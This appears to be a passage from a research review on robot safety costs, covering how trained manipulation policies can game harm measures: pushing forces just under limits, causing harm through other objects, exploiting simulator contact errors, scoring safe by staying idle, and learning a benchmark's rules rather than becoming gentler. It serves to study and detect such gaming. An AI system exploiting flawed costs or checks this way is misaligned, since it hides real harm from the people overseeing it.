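A small error in the check can cause much more harm when the robot picks the best approved candidate instead of a random one. Suppose 10% of a robot's candidate movements are harmful and the check wrongly approves a tenth of those, so one candidate in 100 is harmful but approved. A robot that picks an approved movement at random does harm about 1% of the time. If it generates 16 candidates and picks the fastest approved one, it does harm about 15% of the time, assuming harmful movements are always faster than harmless ones.

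Training searches through far more movements than ordinary recordings contain. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, explains that a score can match human judgements on ordinary recordings and still fail on the behaviour that training produces. The survey cites controlled measurements of this effect in language models, but reports that nobody had yet run the equivalent for robots.

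For each way a policy can have low costs while causing harm or appearing safe, the table separates whether it occurs at all from whether training makes it more common.

| Route | Does it occur in experiments? | Does training make it more common? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that no rule measures | Probably, in simulation | Yes for a related failure under a visual reward, only argued for harm costs |
| Force just under the limit | Yes, in simulation | Only argued |
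| Harm through another object | Yes, in simulation | Only argued |
| Simulator contact errors | Yes, in simulation | Reported for task rewards, only argued for harm costs |
| Doing nothing | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in simulated driving |

### Harm that no rule measures

The closest robot experiment used a reward rather than a cost. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies using Robometer, a learned model that scores images of the robot's work. Robometer could still give a good score when the robot moved an object the instruction didn't name, and training made some of these errors more common.

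*CriticHack* removed the error by copying the simulator's final state, putting the unnamed objects back where they started, and scoring new images of the result. On a stacking task, three training runs with this corrected reward ended with no wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On a real robot, policies trained with the corrected reward had a wrong-object failure rate 13.3 percentage points lower (±10.0) than the Robometer policies, and the same success rate.

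A simpler correction, cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on a drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. A harm cost that penalizes any movement of unnamed objects could have the same problem.

SafeVLA-Bench's trial rule on contact torque gives a more direct example of an unmeasured harm. The LIBERO recordings already contained the torque signal, so scoring 600 episodes from three policies took 1.3 seconds on one processor core. The rule flagged 31 episodes, or 4.0 to 6.5% of each policy's total. Median peak torque was between 17 and 26 newton-metres, but the highest was about 240, compared with the rule's limit of 87.

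Fan and colleagues say that the torque rule mostly flags episodes that the existing rules don't. This is true for each existing rule separately, but may not be for all of them together. Their published rates and correlations imply that, of the 31 episodes the torque rule flagged, the force rule also flagged about 6, the self-collision rule about 8 and the displacement rule about 10. The existing rules had passed between 7 and 17 of the 31, depending on how much those groups overlap.

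Those 7 to 17 episodes may not have involved real harm, since the rule had no defensible threshold. The policies also weren't trained on SafeVLA-Bench's rules, so the trial can't show whether training on them would make the policies pry instead of push.

### Force kept just under the limit

A policy that presses on a cupboard with 199 newtons for ten seconds has no cost under a 200-newton limit. If pressing harder or moving faster earns more reward, the best policy under that cost will apply forces right up to the limit.

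Suppose the reward favours finishing quickly. At MuJoCo's default contact setting, the 2-kilogram gripper from the earlier examples hits the shelf with a peak force of about 200 newtons for every metre per second of speed. Landing at 0.1 metres per second produces 20 newtons, and landing at 0.995 produces 199. Both landings have zero cost, so training favours the faster one. With the stiffer contact setting used earlier, the faster landing would peak at about 800 newtons.

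No published study appears to have shown a robot policy learning to keep its contact forces just below the limit. When Fan and colleagues lowered the force limit from 200 to 100 newtons, the safe share fell by 17 percentage points in LIBERO and 23 in RoboCasa-365, so forces between 100 and 200 newtons are common. But most of those policies learned by imitation, without a force limit, so their training did not favour forces just below one. To look for this behaviour, an engineer could compare peak forces before and after training. A new cluster between 180 and 200 newtons would suggest that the policy had learned to stay just under the 200-newton limit.

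### Harm through another object

A cost that covers only contact between the robot and a wineglass is zero if the robot's forearm pushes a bottle into the glass. In the simulated shelving task of Balaji and colleagues, policies trained on unfiltered demonstrations often placed the cereal box near or against fragile items. The box could then damage those items without the arm touching them.

A rule on the movement of bystander objects covers much of this harm because it counts any movement, whatever the cause. But SafeVLA-Bench could apply the rule in only a third of its RoboCasa-365 episodes (2,700 of 8,100), compared with 85% of its LIBERO episodes. In the other RoboCasa-365 episodes, the robot could knock over a glass with a bottle and still be marked safe if forces and other signals stayed within their limits.

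A cost on robot contact could plausibly teach a policy to push things with whatever the robot is holding, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

### Contact errors in the simulator

Solid parts can overlap in simulation. *IndustReal* (2023), which studies assembly tasks such as putting a peg in a hole, warns that a reinforcement-learning agent can exploit such inaccurate collisions to increase its reward. Its solution ignores the reward from any episode in which parts overlap by more than 1 millimetre, and weights the reward from the others according to the depth of overlap. This combination worked best both for avoiding overlap and for learning the insertion.

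*ConCent* (2026) likewise reports that policies trained in simulation often exploit unrealistic contact and then fail on a real robot. These reports concern task rewards, but the same contact errors could also hide harm. For example, a simulated finger that sinks into a glass may register only a modest force when a real finger would crack the glass.

Researchers often don't check whether the hand and the object overlap when the finished policy runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, finds that studies measure this overlap, if at all, on the reference motion the policy is supposed to copy. A policy can therefore score well even when part of the object is inside a finger.

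Simulator contact errors can also distort scores even when the policy hasn't learned to exploit them. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that correctly placed a can in a basket. PhysX then wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall, which weren't touching, and threw the can out at 22 metres per second. The robot wasn't touching the can, so a cost on robot contact would be zero, but a cost on object speed would wrongly penalise the policy.

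On five container tasks, 19 of this policy's successful episodes contained an error of this general kind. In some of them, the can may have flown out of the basket and landed back in it. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations had the same problem, so the policy had not learned to cause these throws.

Zhou and colleagues point out that SafeVLA-Bench treats the simulated physics as correct. They found that some objects in LIBERO start an episode inside the surface supporting them. This overlap might explain why Fan and colleagues recorded more than 200 newtons in the first frame from one LIBERO starting state.

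### Doing nothing

A robot that never moves breaks no contact rules, so a policy can have a high share of safe episodes because it is idle. To check for this, Fan and colleagues counted the episodes in which the robot never registered an external contact force. They found none in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task group, and such episodes made up at most 7.2% of any other combination. Excluding them changed the share of safe episodes by at most 3.8 percentage points.

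Inaction therefore did little to inflate SafeVLA-Bench's scores, at least by this measure. The check is lenient because brushing the table once counts as activity. Peng and colleagues required the robot to touch a task object, and on their benchmark this requirement made untrained policies look much less safe.

Training can also make a policy less active, as in the simulated driving experiments with CLIP, where more episodes had no collision cost but very little reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* excludes systems that decline to act from its definition. This exclusion is reasonable when stopping leaves the scene safe, but less so when the task is to turn off a stove under an empty pan. A robot that never reaches the knob fails that task, but SafeVLA-Bench would still mark the episode safe.

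### Preference training on the benchmark's own labels

Fan and colleagues also tested whether their safety labels could improve a policy. From their repeated runs of π0.5, they collected 607 pairs of successful episodes with the same starting state, one safe and one unsafe. They then trained the policy to favour the safe episode by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\log\left(1+e^{\beta\left[(L(e^+)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^+))-(L(e^-)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^-))\right]}\right)+\lambda L(e^+)$$

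Here e⁺ is the safe episode and e⁻ the unsafe one. L is the policy's average error in reproducing an episode's actions, and L_ref is the error of the original policy. The first term falls when training improves the policy's match to the safe episode more than its match to the unsafe one. The second term keeps the policy good at reproducing safe successes. The constants β and λ, set to 200 and 20, control the strength of the two effects. Force and displacement don't appear in the formula, so the policy learns about them only through the safe and unsafe labels.

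The safe share rose from 85.0% to 90.8% (the average of three training runs), while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Each policy attempted the same 200 test episodes.

| Policy | Success | Safe episodes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 99.5% | 85.0% | 29 |
| Training run 1 | 100.0% | 94.5% | 11 |
| Training run 2 | 97.0% | 89.5% | 16 |
| Training run 3 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 22 |

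All three runs improved when tested from starting states that were not in the training data. Further imitation training on randomly chosen successes, without safety labels, gave a safe share of 84.0%, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the best run removed 18 unsafe successes and the worst removed 7.

Because the same rules supplied both the labels and the score, this is good evidence that a policy can learn those rules on familiar tasks, but weak evidence that it does less damage. Almost all the violations in the training data were bystander objects moving more than 5 millimetres. Two tasks, lifting a bowl off a ramekin and picking up a bowl beside a cookie box, accounted for 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes. The policy may simply have learned to disturb the ramekin and the box less, which doesn't necessarily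 mean it would break them less often.

The violations that remained were only slightly milder, with an average severity of about 0.65, compared with 0.71 before training.

An independent measure would help show whether the policy became gentler or only learned the 5-millimetre rule. The contact-torque signal could be a first check because it wasn't used for the labels, although it is closely related to contact force. Tests with real ramekins would be much better evidence. A policy that moved the ramekins less but gripped them hard enough to chip the rims could still improve its SafeVLA-Bench score.

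### Tests that expose hidden harm

Some problems can show up before training. *CriticHack* compares the scores of good and bad executions by the initial policy to see whether the reward scores the bad ones higher. A designer could test a harm cost the same way, by checking that episodes with known damage have higher costs than similar episodes without damage. A cost that passes this test may still become unreliable during training, because the trained policy may cause kinds of harm that the initial policy never did.

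The best check on a trained policy is a harm measure that was not used in training. Among the studies of harm costs, the Franka test by Balaji and colleagues comes closest to this. People judged the attempts by visible toppling and spills, so the improvement is more convincing than a better DamageSim score would have been.

Re-scoring the same recordings with different limits takes almost no extra work. Fan and colleagues did this for their main benchmark results. For the preference-trained policies, limits of 3 and 10 millimetres would help show whether the policies left bystander objects alone or only kept the objects' movement just below 5 millimetres. Re-scoring can't reveal harm that would appear only in a signal nobody recorded.

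An engineer can also change the simulator's physics settings. The software from Zhou and colleagues replays an episode's recorded actions exactly, then reruns them with one solver setting changed. They traced the thrown cans to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and no episode contained the error. To test a harm cost, an engineer could rerun low-cost episodes with stiffer contacts and look for forces that rise sharply. Because the rerun uses the recorded actions, it doesn't show how the policy would have reacted to the stiffer contacts.

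Video review can find harms that no one wrote a rule for. Fan and colleagues used it to find the unsafe successes in their small SO-101 test, and Zhou and colleagues had people judge their flagged clips frame by frame. But a video of a thrown can shows the can flying, not what launched it, so reviewers also need the recorded contacts. Wan and colleagues write that studies rarely report how often the human judges are wrong. Having two people label each video separately would at least show how often they disagree.

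None of these studies reports systematically inspecting real objects for hidden damage after each attempt. Such inspection would be the most direct test of a breakage cost, but it needs many attempts when breakage is rare. A laboratory would need about 590 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in breakage from 5% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to check every dish for chips and cracks before each attempt to avoid blaming the robot for old damage.
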